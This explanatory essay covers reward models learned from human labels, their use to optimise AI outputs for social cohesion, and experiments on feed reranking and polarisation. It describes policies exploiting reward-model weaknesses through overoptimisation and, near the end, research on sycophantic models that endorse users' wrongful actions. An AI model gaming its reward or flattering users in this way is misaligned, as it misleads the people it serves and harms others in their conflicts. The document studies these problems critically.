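# Optimising AI Outputs for Social Outcomes with Reward Models Learned from Human Labels

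## Reward models and social objectives

A reward model is a neural network trained on human judgements of an AI system's outputs to score new ones. Developers of language models either generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one, or use the scores to train the system to write higher-scoring answers. The target is usually an answer that the person asking will like. More recently, researchers have used reward models for targets that concern groups, such as a statement that both sides of a dispute can accept, or a news feed that leaves its readers less hostile to the opposing political party. For these targets, a higher score means a better outcome for the group only under assumptions that matter much less for an ordinary chatbot.

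In a hypothetical town, most shopkeepers oppose a plan to close the high street to cars, and most parents of young children support it. The council has called a public meeting and wants to open it with a short written statement about the dispute, drafted by a language model. It hopes residents will leave the meeting trusting the other side a little more and readier to work with it. Nobody can write down a formula for a statement that does this, but residents can read two drafts and say which one they think is better.

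### From labels to a score

The method relies on that ability to compare. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs without giving them the task's score. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. In some domains they found this easier than scoring each clip on its own, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to text, using nearly 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Earlier work on text had mostly rewarded systems for output that shared words with a human-written reference text. According to Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, this led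 systems to produce clumsy language that scored well.

Each choice between two drafts is a label, meaning one human judgement of an output. To turn a pile of labels into scores, one needs a model of how people choose, and the standard one dates from 1952, when the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on training language models, derives it in two steps. Give every draft a positive strength p, and let the chance that a judge picks A over B be A's share of the combined strength, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Then write each strength as the exponential of a score r, which can be any number, positive or negative. The share becomes:

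P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose draft A scores 2.4 and draft B scores 1.4. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that A will win 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, of comparisons. The prediction is 50% for a gap of 0, 88% for a gap of 2, and 95% for a gap of 3. Scores of 102.4 and 101.4 would also give 73%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can reveal only differences between scores. A score of 2.4 therefore doesn't measure an absolute amount of goodwill or anything else. Christiano and colleagues liken the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins and the zero point is arbitrary.

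The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. For each label, training computes the probability of the resident's choice under the current scores. The penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. If A scores 1 higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 when a resident picks A and 1.31 when a resident picks B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty. If 73 out of 100 residents pick A, the total is lowest when A scores almost exactly 1 higher than B.

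The network takes text as input, so it can score drafts that no resident has read, which makes it more useful than a table of scores for the drafts they have read. The formula also lets the model make predictions about pairs that nobody has compared. If draft A scores 1 point higher than B, and B scores 1 point higher than C, the model predicts that residents will prefer A to C 88% of the time.

Real labels are noisy. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%, however wide the gap between the two options' scores. On the Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues' hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The score also reflects more than quality. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert lists tone, format, length,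 the labeller's culture and the labelling interface among the things a reward model combines into one number.

### Two ways to use the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection. The language model writes n drafts, the reward model scores them, and the council receives the one with the highest score. The language model itself does not change. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes the method as widely used in practice.

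Generating more drafts and selecting the one with the highest score raises the expected score, but the returns shrink quickly. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the selected draft beats a fresh draft from the same model at most n/(n+1) of the time, when the same score decides the winner. If no two drafts tie, each of the n+1 drafts is equally likely to score highest, so the selected draft wins 94% of the time with 16 drafts and 99% with 100.

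Selection also changes the kind of draft the town sees. Researchers usually measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each draft, they divide its probability after selection by its probability under the original model and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over many drafts from the new source, and it is zero if nothing has changed. Beirami and colleagues show that log n − (n−1)/n, which researchers had long treated as the exact value for best-of-n, is an upper limit. This limit is about 1.8 for 16 drafts and 5.9 for 1,000, but the true value can be far lower. If a model can write only two drafts, each with probability one half, the divergence never exceeds 0.69, because selection can at most make the model always produce the same one.

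The other use of the score is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's own weights. The model writes a draft, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring drafts more probable. After many rounds, the model writes such drafts on the first attempt. The system being trained is called the policy, a term that also covers systems whose outputs are only selected by score.

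Left alone, this process can run a long way from where it started. Liu and colleagues warn that the policy may drift and exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of getting better. The standard remedy subtracts a penalty for distance from the starting policy. In Stiennon and colleagues' version, the reward for a draft y in response to a prompt x is:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) ]

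Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y when given x, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If training has made a draft 100 times as probable, the logarithm is 4.6, and with β at 0.1 the draft's score falls by 0.46. The average of this logarithm over the policy's drafts is the KL divergence from the starting policy. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained.

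The best policy under this reward multiplies each draft's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting policy writes only drafts A and B, equally often, and A scores 1 higher. With β at 1, the trained policy writes A 73% of the time. With β at 0.2, it writes A more than 99% of the time, even though B still wins about a quarter of the labelled comparisons. Lowering β, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, is enough to turn a modest majority in the labels into near-certainty in the output.

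Practitioners have set the size of the penalty in different ways. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 10* that the first such work on language models set a target KL divergence and used a controller to adjust β to meet it. Later recipes mostly used a small constant β, and several 2026 recipes for tool-using agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit the penalty. Lambert links this decline to the use of rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, which are much harder to overoptimise than a learned score. No program can check whether shopkeepers and parents trust each other more, so a system for the town meeting would still need a learned score, and the older reasons for a penalty would still apply.

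### What makes an objective social

A social objective is a target defined by effects on relations among people. The council's hope is a social objective because it concerns how shopkeepers and parents will regard and treat one another. One can't find that out by asking a single resident whether the statement was good.

Most systems that rank or write things for people optimise for something other than social outcomes. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) observe in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* that social media feeds mostly optimise clicks, views, comments and likes as proxies for each user's satisfaction and ultimately for the platform's revenue. A feed can satisfy each user individually and still set users against each other. In the town, the closest equivalent to a user is the council clerk who asked for the draft, and the clerk may be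 delighted with a crisp half-page that enrages the shopkeepers.

A social objective is an effect on people, but it is also easily confused with a property of the text. A draft can be courteous in every line and still leave out the shopkeepers' main point, that they expect to lose their delivery access. Jia and colleagues measured text and effect separately. They had GPT-4 rate political posts on eight anti-democratic attitudes, including support for partisan violence and distrust of others, and used the ratings to reorder a feed. Because the ratings described only the posts, they had to ask readers how warmly they felt towards the opposing party, using a feeling thermometer, to find out whether the reordering did any good.

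Agreement on a text is also different from better relations between groups, although it comes closer. If 80% of residents sign a statement, they may have done so because it commits nobody to anything, and their view of the other camp may not have changed. Conversely, a meeting that rejects every draft might still be the first at which the two camps heard each other out. Consensus-writing systems search for statements that a group will endorse, so whether relations also improve has to be established separately.

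Rewarding the system for the social outcome itself, instead of using human labels, is difficult partly because the outcome arrives late, only once per meeting, and also depends on everything else that happened in the room. Even in a game, this is a poor signal to learn from. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained language models on games such as Werewolf and Avalon, in which players with secret roles talk, accuse and vote. When the only reward was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, results were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 during training but finished at about 0.38. When the researchers instead rewarded models for the narrower skill of working out from the conversation who was on which side, one model's accuracy at this in Avalon rose from about 55% to 78%.

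These games have an undisputed winner, and a developer can replay them thousands of times. A town meeting has neither advantage, so developers are more tempted to use a signal that arrives sooner and more often. Labels of single drafts are cheap and arrive the same afternoon, but they help only if the drafts that win comparisons also improve relations.

### The four assumptions

Put as an argument, the case for training or selecting drafts by their score runs as follows.

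1. The outcome can be measured. Some observable quantity, such as residents' answers to a survey after the meeting, goes up when relations between the camps improve and down when they get worse.
2. Labels track the outcome. The drafts that residents prefer when they compare them are, by and large, the drafts that would raise that quantity.
3. The labels of different people can be combined. There is a way to merge the judgements of shopkeepers and parents into one number per draft, and that number ranks the drafts correctly for the town as a whole.
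4. The score stays accurate under optimisation. It ranks drafts correctly even among those that the system finds by searching or training for a high score.

Therefore, raising the score improves the outcome.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Without a measure of the outcome, "improves" is undefined, and nobody could check whether the labels track the outcome. If they don't, a reward model that predicts the labels perfectly will steer the system towards drafts that residents like to read, whatever those drafts do to the town. The premise about combining labels is easy to overlook because the Bradley-Terry formula already builds in a way of combining them. It has a single r for each draft and no term for who made the comparison, so a 73% majority drawn evenly from both camps produces the same score as a 73% majority made up mostly of parents.

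The reward model must also stay accurate under optimisation, because the labels cover only the drafts that residents read. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on the method, Lambert distinguishes the proxy reward, which is the score a system optimises, from the true reward, which is what its designers want. A proxy can agree with the true reward on every draft in the training set and still differ from it on kinds of draft that no resident has compared. Selection and training both favour unusually high scores, where such drafts are likely to appear. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target.

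Stiennon and colleagues had to assume less. They wanted summaries that they themselves would judge to be good, and they trained their labellers to judge the quality of summaries as they did. The labels therefore closely matched the goal, and there was little conflict among labellers to resolve, so most of the risk was in the fourth premise. In the town, residents label drafts one at a time and in private, but the outcome is how they later treat people who would have labelled those drafts differently.

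## What social cohesion is and why it is hard to measure

The council hopes that residents will trust one another more and work together more readily. Those are two different outcomes, and people who write about social cohesion usually include others: warmth towards the other side, respect for rules that let the other side win, and the absence of violence. These outcomes do not always occur together. For example, a shopkeeper may be fond of the parents at the school gate and still want the council to ignore a vote that the parents win. Anyone testing the assumption that the outcome is measurable must first decide which outcome they mean.

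Most of the evidence comes from party politics in the United States. In *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) asked the same large sample of Democrats and Republicans about all five outcomes and scored the answers on scales from 0 to 100. Their questions are typical of the field.

| Outcome | Usual measure | What it misses |
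|---|---|---|
| Trust | Asking whether most people can be trusted or one has to be careful | Who "most people" are. A shopkeeper may be thinking of other shopkeepers. |
| Warmth towards the other side | A "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm) | What people would do. Two people with the same feelings may also choose different numbers. |
| Willingness to cooperate | Asking how comfortable people are with friends from the other party, or how much they want the parties' politicians to work together | Whether they would still cooperate if it cost them something |
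| Support for democratic rules | Agreement with statements such as that one's own party should reject elections it loses | Whether people would punish a rule-breaker on their own side |
| Absence of violence | Asking how far violence by one's own party would be justified | The few people who might act. Most answers are already close to zero. |

Among people who received no treatment, average support for undemocratic practices was 26.5 out of 100, but average willingness to vote for a candidate of their own party who had broken democratic principles was 52.5. A survey with questions only about principles would have missed this willingness.

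The thermometer is crude, but its ratings provide some information about behaviour, at least in a single choice over a small sum. Voelkel and colleagues gave participants 50 cents to divide with a stranger who supported the other party, and untreated participants gave away 17.6 cents on average. The treatments that raised warmth most also tended to raise giving most, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two sets of effects.

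Even so, the way researchers combine thermometer ratings can mislead. Affective polarisation is usually the gap between how warmly people rate their own side and the other. Suppose a parent rates parents at 80 and shopkeepers at 30, a gap of 50. The gap falls to 40 if the parent's rating of shopkeepers rises to 40, but also if their rating of parents drops to 70 and they feel no warmer towards shopkeepers. Some studies avoid this problem by reporting only warmth towards the other side, often under the name "partisan animosity", so two studies of "polarisation" may report different quantities. Studies of AI-written statements often include neither measure. For example, the main study of the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for a group to endorse, did not measure relations between the opposing sides.

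### Liking opponents and respecting the rules

Lowering animosity between partisans does not reliably lower their support for undemocratic practices or violence, although many researchers and campaigners have assumed that warmer feelings bring such benefits. Voelkel and colleagues designed their study partly to check this assumption. They invited proposals for online treatments, received 252, chose 25, and tested them on 32,059 Americans. Twenty-three of the treatments lowered partisan animosity, and the average reduction across all 25 was 5.0 points. Only six lowered support for undemocratic practices, and five lowered support for partisan violence.

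With 25 treatments, the researchers could also check whether those that had a large effect on one outcome tended to have a large effect on another. A correlation of 1 would mean that the effects on two outcomes rose and fell together, and 0 that they were unrelated. Effects on animosity correlated at 0.73 with effects on distrust of people in general, and at 0.71 with effects on reluctance to have friends in the other party. The correlation was only 0.25 for support for undemocratic practices and −0.02 for support for violence. Academics and practitioners who forecast the results expected about 0.5 for both.

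Some treatments improved one outcome and worsened another. One message told people that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of political conflict. It cut animosity by 10.2 points, the second-largest reduction of the 25 treatments, but raised support for undemocratic practices. A system that chose messages for their effect on animosity would have ranked this one near the top. A video about countries where democracy had broken down cut support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but raised support for partisan violence by 2.3 points.

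Earlier experiments had already given reason to doubt that reducing affective polarisation improves other political outcomes. *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes* (Voelkel, Chu and colleagues, 2022) covered 8,385 people. Scientific American reported that thinking about a friend in the other party, or learning that opponents were less extreme than they had thought, reduced people's polarisation but not their anti-democratic attitudes. *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* (Broockman, Kalla and Westwood, 2023) reported five experiments with 12,341 people, which moved affective polarisation by the equivalent of three decades of change. Answers to general questions about personal relations shifted, but the researchers found no evidence of an effect on many political outcomes, including how people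 reacted to information about their own representatives in Congress.

In the megastudy, however, treatments that reduced animosity also tended to reduce willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates, arguably the attitude with the most direct consequences. In *Does affective polarization contribute to democratic backsliding in America?*, Druckman, Green and Iyengar (2023) found little evidence of a direct link between affective polarisation and democratic decline, but they think polarisation has probably made democracy work less well and that efforts to reduce it are worthwhile.

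The United States may also be a poor guide to other places. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes a 2026 experiment by Harteveld, Berntzen and colleagues that asked people in nine democracies to write down at least three things that supporters of their most-liked and least-liked parties had in common. Across the nine countries combined, warmth towards the disliked group rose by almost four points, people became less willing to avoid or discriminate against its members, and support for its right to stand in elections increased. Support for aggression didn't change. The American sample showed little sign of these wider benefits. Berntzen warns that researchers have treated the United States as a standard model when it may be unusual.

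Reducing hostility sometimes strengthens support for democratic rules and sometimes doesn't. A reward designer can use a feeling thermometer as a fairly good proxy for personal warmth and perhaps for general trust. If the aim includes following democratic rules or avoiding violence, those need their own measures.

### From a survey to a feed

Even a good survey measure can't rank posts, because it describes people. To score posts, Jia and colleagues built a "societal objective function", a ranking goal based on a concept that social scientists have defined and tested. Theirs uses the same eight attitudes as Voelkel and colleagues' megastudy.

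Jia and colleagues began with a codebook, a set of written rules for rating posts. They gathered 10,000 political Facebook posts from January 2023 and sampled 405 with widely varying engagement. Two researchers rated how strongly each post would promote each of the eight attitudes in its readers, on a scale from 1 to 3. For partisan animosity, they looked for name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post scored 1 if it had neither, 2 if it had one, and 3 if it had both. Adding the eight ratings gave each post a total between 8 and 24.

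The two raters agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.895 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This is good evidence that the rules were clear, but it doesn't show that high-scoring posts make readers more hostile.

Next, the researchers turned the codebook into instructions for GPT-4, refined them on 205 of the posts, and tested them on the other 200. GPT-4's totals had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human ones. Agreement varied widely between attitudes. Alpha was 0.81 for partisan animosity but −0.09, slightly worse than chance, for support for undemocratic practices. The human raters had given 99% of the test posts the lowest score for that attitude, so GPT-4 had very few examples of it to match.

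The instructions for rating support for undemocratic practices also mix content with tone. A post that insults the other party but supports no undemocratic practice scores 2. To score 3, a post must support such a practice, call people names, and be emotional or exaggerated. A calm, polite argument for ignoring an election result fits none of the rules. Jia and colleagues note that this scale contributed little to the totals, since nearly every post scored 1 on it. But if a system learned to write posts with low totals, polite arguments like this would be an obvious concern.

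The researchers then built a mock social network and tested whether the order of posts affected readers. In March 2023, they randomly assigned 1,380 Democrats and Republicans to one of six feeds or to no feed. Participants with a feed read 60 political posts in about seven minutes. Compared with a feed ranked by engagement, a feed that moved high-scoring posts to the bottom reduced partisan animosity by 5.0 points on a 100-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Replacing those posts with pro-democratic ones reduced it by 4.5 points. None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices.

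That first test used the human ratings. In June 2023, the team repeated it with 558 new participants and added a feed ranked by GPT-4's scores. Average animosity was 74.8 after the engagement feed, 69.0 after the feed ranked by human ratings, and 69.3 after the GPT-4 feed. So GPT-4's scores could replace the human ratings with almost no loss of effect. In both experiments, animosity fell mainly among people with weak party loyalties.

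It is less clear that the score itself reduced animosity. In the first experiment, animosity differed by only 0.2 points between people who saw a chronological feed and those whose feed moved high-scoring posts down. People who saw no feed had the lowest animosity, 8.1 points below the engagement group. The experiment may mostly show that engagement ranking does harm, and Jia and colleagues suggest that it may pose the greatest risk.

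### Experiments on real feeds

Chronological feeds did not change affective polarisation in two field experiments reviewed in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). One gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds around the 2020 US election, and the other, published in 2026, switched X users between algorithmic and chronological feeds. Jia and colleagues offer a plausible reason why their own results differed. Their mock feed contained only political posts, whereas by one estimate they cite, only about 2% of posts on Facebook are political. They also measured feelings minutes after people had finished reading.

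*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) applied the eight-attitude score to posts on X. *Science* published a later version of the study in 2025. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, a language model scored the political posts, and the extension reordered the feed before it appeared on screen. The researchers counted a post as polarising if it expressed at least four of the eight attitudes. They recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and before the intervention about a third of the posts that participants saw concerned politics or social issues. About a tenth of all posts were polarising by this definition.

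The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with three days of normal use followed by seven days of reordering. It included two experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension pushed polarising posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it added such posts, which raised exposure by 23%. In all, 1,256 people completed the final survey.

People who saw fewer polarising posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). People who saw more of them gave ratings 2.5 degrees colder than their control group did (0.2 to 4.8). Each result alone would be weak evidence because its interval nearly reaches zero, but together they are more convincing because the two experiments used different people and moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted. People who saw fewer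 of these posts also reported less anger and sadness when asked in the feed. The survey afterwards showed no such difference, so the effect on emotions may have been brief.

Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party only on the day after the experiment ended, so they can't say how long the change lasted. In the megastudy, effects on partisan animosity had shrunk to roughly a third of their original size about two weeks after treatment, and effects on support for undemocratic practices had shrunk to 7%. Unlike a one-off exercise, reranking could continue indefinitely on a platform, but a longer experiment would be needed to find out whether the effect would persist, grow or wear off.

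Stray and colleagues ran one. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension altered the feeds of volunteers on Facebook, Reddit and X, and they analysed 9,386 people. They compared normal ranking with five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers:

- The extension moved up posts that classifiers rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
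- It did the same but also moved down posts with insults, moral outrage and similar features.
- It replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- It replaced them with posts likely to appeal to both parties, an idea related to the Community Notes algorithm on X.
- It added news from reliable sources with a range of political views.

Taken together, the five methods lowered an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no significant effect on support for partisan violence or on empathy with the other party, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Only two methods on their own had significant effects on polarisation: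 adding news, and the method that also moved down insults and outrage. The estimates for the other three were in the same direction.

The 1.5 points and Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 measure different things, although Stray and colleagues compare them. The 2.1 is a change in warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. Participants in the longer experiment felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, so the gap narrowed partly because they liked their own party less.

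The statistical evidence is also modest. Stray and colleagues registered ten primary outcomes in advance. If none of them had changed and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one result passing the usual 5% threshold. The finding is more credible because five quite different methods produced effects in the same direction, and because it agrees with Piccardi and colleagues. Both effects are probably real but small, and designers should expect similarly small changes.

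A classifier can measure something other than what it is named for. Stray and colleagues had planned to reward posts for "nuance" but dropped that classifier from both methods that would have used it, because it responded mostly to comment length.

### Why the field is harder than the laboratory

A change of two points is hard to detect because people differ so much to begin with. Suppose the council tests two opening statements and asks residents to rate the other camp on a thermometer. Ratings have a standard deviation of σ, and n residents see each statement. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference δ at the usual 5% threshold, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the threshold and 0.84 for the 80% chance. Solving for n gives:

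n = 2 × 2.8² × σ² / δ²

With a standard deviation of 25 and a difference of 2 points, a study needs about 2,450 residents per group, or 4,900 in all. Halving the difference to 1 point quadruples this to about 9,800 per group.

Asking people the same question beforehand greatly reduces the sample a study needs. If people's ratings before and after have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier rating cuts the required sample to 36% of its size, or about 880 people per group. Piccardi and colleagues adjusted for earlier ratings, and estimated from a pilot study that their sample gave them a 95% chance of detecting a 2-degree effect. But their published interval implies a standard error of about 1 degree, and a real 2-degree effect would then reach significance only about half the time. When studies have so little power, the estimates that do reach significance tend to be too large.

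Many participants also drop out before a study ends. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, 17,095 people installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and met the other conditions for analysis, and 3,739 (22% of those who installed it) answered the final survey. A council whose study lost participants at the same rate would have to recruit about 11,000 residents per group to finish with 2,450. Stray and colleagues found no sign that people left some groups faster than others, which makes the comparison between groups more trustworthy. But this doesn't show how the methods would affect people who remove the extension soon after installing it.

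Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. Piccardi and colleagues asked people whether the extension had affected their experience of X. About 74% had noticed nothing, and others described changes that the researchers hadn't made, so demand effects probably played little part. The council would find this harder to rule out, because residents who get a questionnaire about mutual respect just after hearing a statement about it can easily guess the desired answer.

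Social cohesion is harder still to measure because the people in a social experiment influence one another. Researchers usually compare two groups on the assumption that what happens to a person in one group doesn't affect anyone in the other. But if a shopkeeper reads a conciliatory statement and is kinder to a neighbour in the control group, who read a different statement, the neighbour's rating rises too. The difference between the groups then shrinks even though the statement worked. Researchers call this interference. It is a particular problem when the objective is social, because the influence that spreads to the control group is part of the intended effect.

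Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. They expect the benefits would be larger, since less polarised users share less polarising material and journalists and politicians might adapt to what the ranking rewards. Their extension also didn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. These are sensible reasons to think that 1.5 points is an underestimate, but the experiment didn't test them, and people who adapt to a ranking don't always do so in the way its designers hoped.

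One remedy is to randomise whole communities, so that people who talk to each other receive the same treatment, but this requires a much larger sample. Suppose the council's statements go to meetings of 50 people, and 5% of the variation in ratings comes from which meeting a person attended. The required sample then grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, from 2,450 residents per statement to about 8,450, spread over about 170 meetings. No town holds that many meetings about one high street, so a council would have to pool results with other towns and other disputes.

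Outside events can also affect measures of cohesion. Both reranking experiments took place around the 2024 presidential election. Random assignment means that such events reach treated and untreated people alike, but the size of an effect in an election season may not carry over to a quieter year. If the council only surveyed residents before and after one meeting, without random assignment, an event that week, such as a delivery van hitting a child, could change their answers far more than the statement did.

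The questions may also mean different things in different countries. In Harteveld, Berntzen and colleagues' nine-country experiment, answers to the questions about support for aggression were much more consistent with one another in Britain (a reliability of 0.88 out of 1) than in Brazil (0.58). Questions about avoiding the other side also worked differently from country to country, perhaps because politics intrudes on work, family and neighbourhood to different degrees. A reward built on one country's survey may therefore measure something else in another.

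### The case for measuring division, and the case for conflict

*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) argues that ignoring division and optimising something easier to measure isn't neutral. Feeds, search engines, news organisations and meeting facilitators direct much of our attention, and so reward some kinds of behaviour over others. When a feed ranks posts by engagement, a person who writes something inflammatory may gain attention, and with it money or influence, at the expense of someone who patiently explains one camp to the other. The paper calls this a "bias toward division". If a company doesn't measure division, its ranking can still have this bias, and the company can't know how large it is.

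People disagree about how much of today's division comes from such incentives, as Ovadya and Thorburn say, and they present their own diagram of the social benefits of bridging as speculative. Their case for measurement can still hold, because it requires only that the choice of what people see has some effect on how they regard one another. Piccardi and colleagues' results, which show effects in both directions, support this. An imperfect measure of cohesion may therefore be better than none, provided that designers use it to spot possible problems and don't treat it as the goal.

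The more serious objection is that a society can have too little conflict. People who are losing their livelihoods or rights have reason to be angry with those responsible, and asking them to feel warmer may amount to asking them to give up. Jia and colleagues accept that anger can be appropriate in response to injustice and that protest is a critical part of politics. But their codebook counts emotion against a post, whatever the emotion is about. This would mostly disadvantage people with a grievance, since those who are content with how things are find it easier to stay calm.

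Ovadya and Thorburn reply that bridging is meant to make conflict more constructive by increasing understanding and trust between people who continue to disagree. It isn't meant to remove conflict or make everyone agree. A parent might learn that shopkeepers care about children's safety too, and still vote to close the street. Stray and colleagues describe a similar aim.

This purpose seems right to many people on both sides of the argument, but measuring warmth with a feeling thermometer can't ensure that it is met. Gidron, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Observational Relationships*, found in a ten-country experiment that policy disputes themselves cause affective polarisation. If so, leaving the dispute out of a statement could improve the reading. A statement that never mentions delivery access may leave the parents feeling warmer towards the shopkeepers than one that explains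 the problem. The survey would record any rise in warmth as an improvement, whether or not anyone had dealt with the deliveries.

A fuller measure would also include whether people on each side felt able to say what they wanted and thought the other side had understood them. Jia and colleagues came closest to this when they asked participants whether their feed threatened freedom of speech. Content warnings sharply raised that concern, but moving posts down the feed without telling participants did not. However, the participants were readers who could not tell which posts had been moved, and the study did not include the people who wrote the posts.

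## What human labels capture and what they miss

Suppose the council decides to judge its statements by a feeling thermometer and separate questions about respect for rules. The town will hold too few meetings to train a reward model on the survey results, so the council asks residents to compare drafts instead, and assumes that the drafts they prefer would leave the two camps on better terms.

There are four gaps between a resident's choice and that outcome. One is that the resident chooses before the effect occurs. A draft that spells out the shopkeepers' delivery problem may make parents uncomfortable when they read it but prevent a quarrel at the meeting two days later. Raters could try to predict such effects, but even specialists find this hard, as the mistaken forecasts for Voelkel and colleagues' megastudy showed.

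Each label also records only one person's judgment, while the effect falls partly on others. A parent may enjoy reading a draft that hints that shopkeepers care more about sales than about children, but the shopkeepers will feel insulted. Similarly, when someone asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel, that person rates the answer and the other party never sees it.

Raters see one output, but a system may send it, or many others like it, to a very large number of people. Suppose 1 resident in 200 would take a certain phrase as a serious insult. A panel of 20 raters has about a 10% chance of including such a person, and the other 19 can outvote them. A leaflet with that phrase, sent to 10,000 residents, would insult about 50 of them. Raters also can't judge from one output how people will adapt to a system they encounter every day. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of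 Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) points out that a ranking algorithm influences which posts people write in the first place.

Finally, the raters may not resemble the people whom the drafts affect. Suppose 70% of parents and 20% of shopkeepers prefer draft A to draft B. If four-fifths of the raters are parents, raters will prefer A in 60% of comparisons, but in a town split evenly between the two groups only 45% of people would. The council can give shopkeepers' labels more weight, but this works only if some shopkeepers took part and their views are typical of shopkeepers in the town. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that the opinions reward models favour on controversial topics poorly match those of several demographic groups. Prompting the models to favour a particular group's views was not enough to fix this.

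### When people prefer the answer that does harm

These gaps matter because, in advice about personal conflicts, the answers people like often aren't good for everyone else. Language models tend to flatter users and agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is in 11 leading models and then tested its effects on 2,405 people.

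The first part of the study used 11,587 prompts of three kinds: requests for general advice, posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. In every Reddit post used, the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A language model recorded whether each answer endorsed what the user had done. On average, the 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They endorsed the user's actions in 51% of the Reddit cases and in 47% of the cases involving harmful acts.

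In the three experiments of the second part, some participants received replies that endorsed their side of a conflict and others received critical replies. In two experiments, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dilemma from the Reddit forum. In the third, they described a real conflict from their past and discussed it with a model for eight turns.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
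|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dilemma, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

*Each percentage compares people who received endorsement with people who received criticism.*

Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author significantly changed these effects. The endorsing replies were less likely to include the other person's point of view, which may help explain why participants felt less need to apologise.

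Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted their source more and were 13% more willing to return to it. The person waiting for an apology did not rate the replies. Participants did not compare two replies side by side, as raters usually do, but a reward model trained on ratings like these would score endorsing replies above critical ones.

The effect on willingness to repair the conflict was smallest in the most realistic experiment, at about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants reported their intentions straight afterwards, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone later apologised. But in messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

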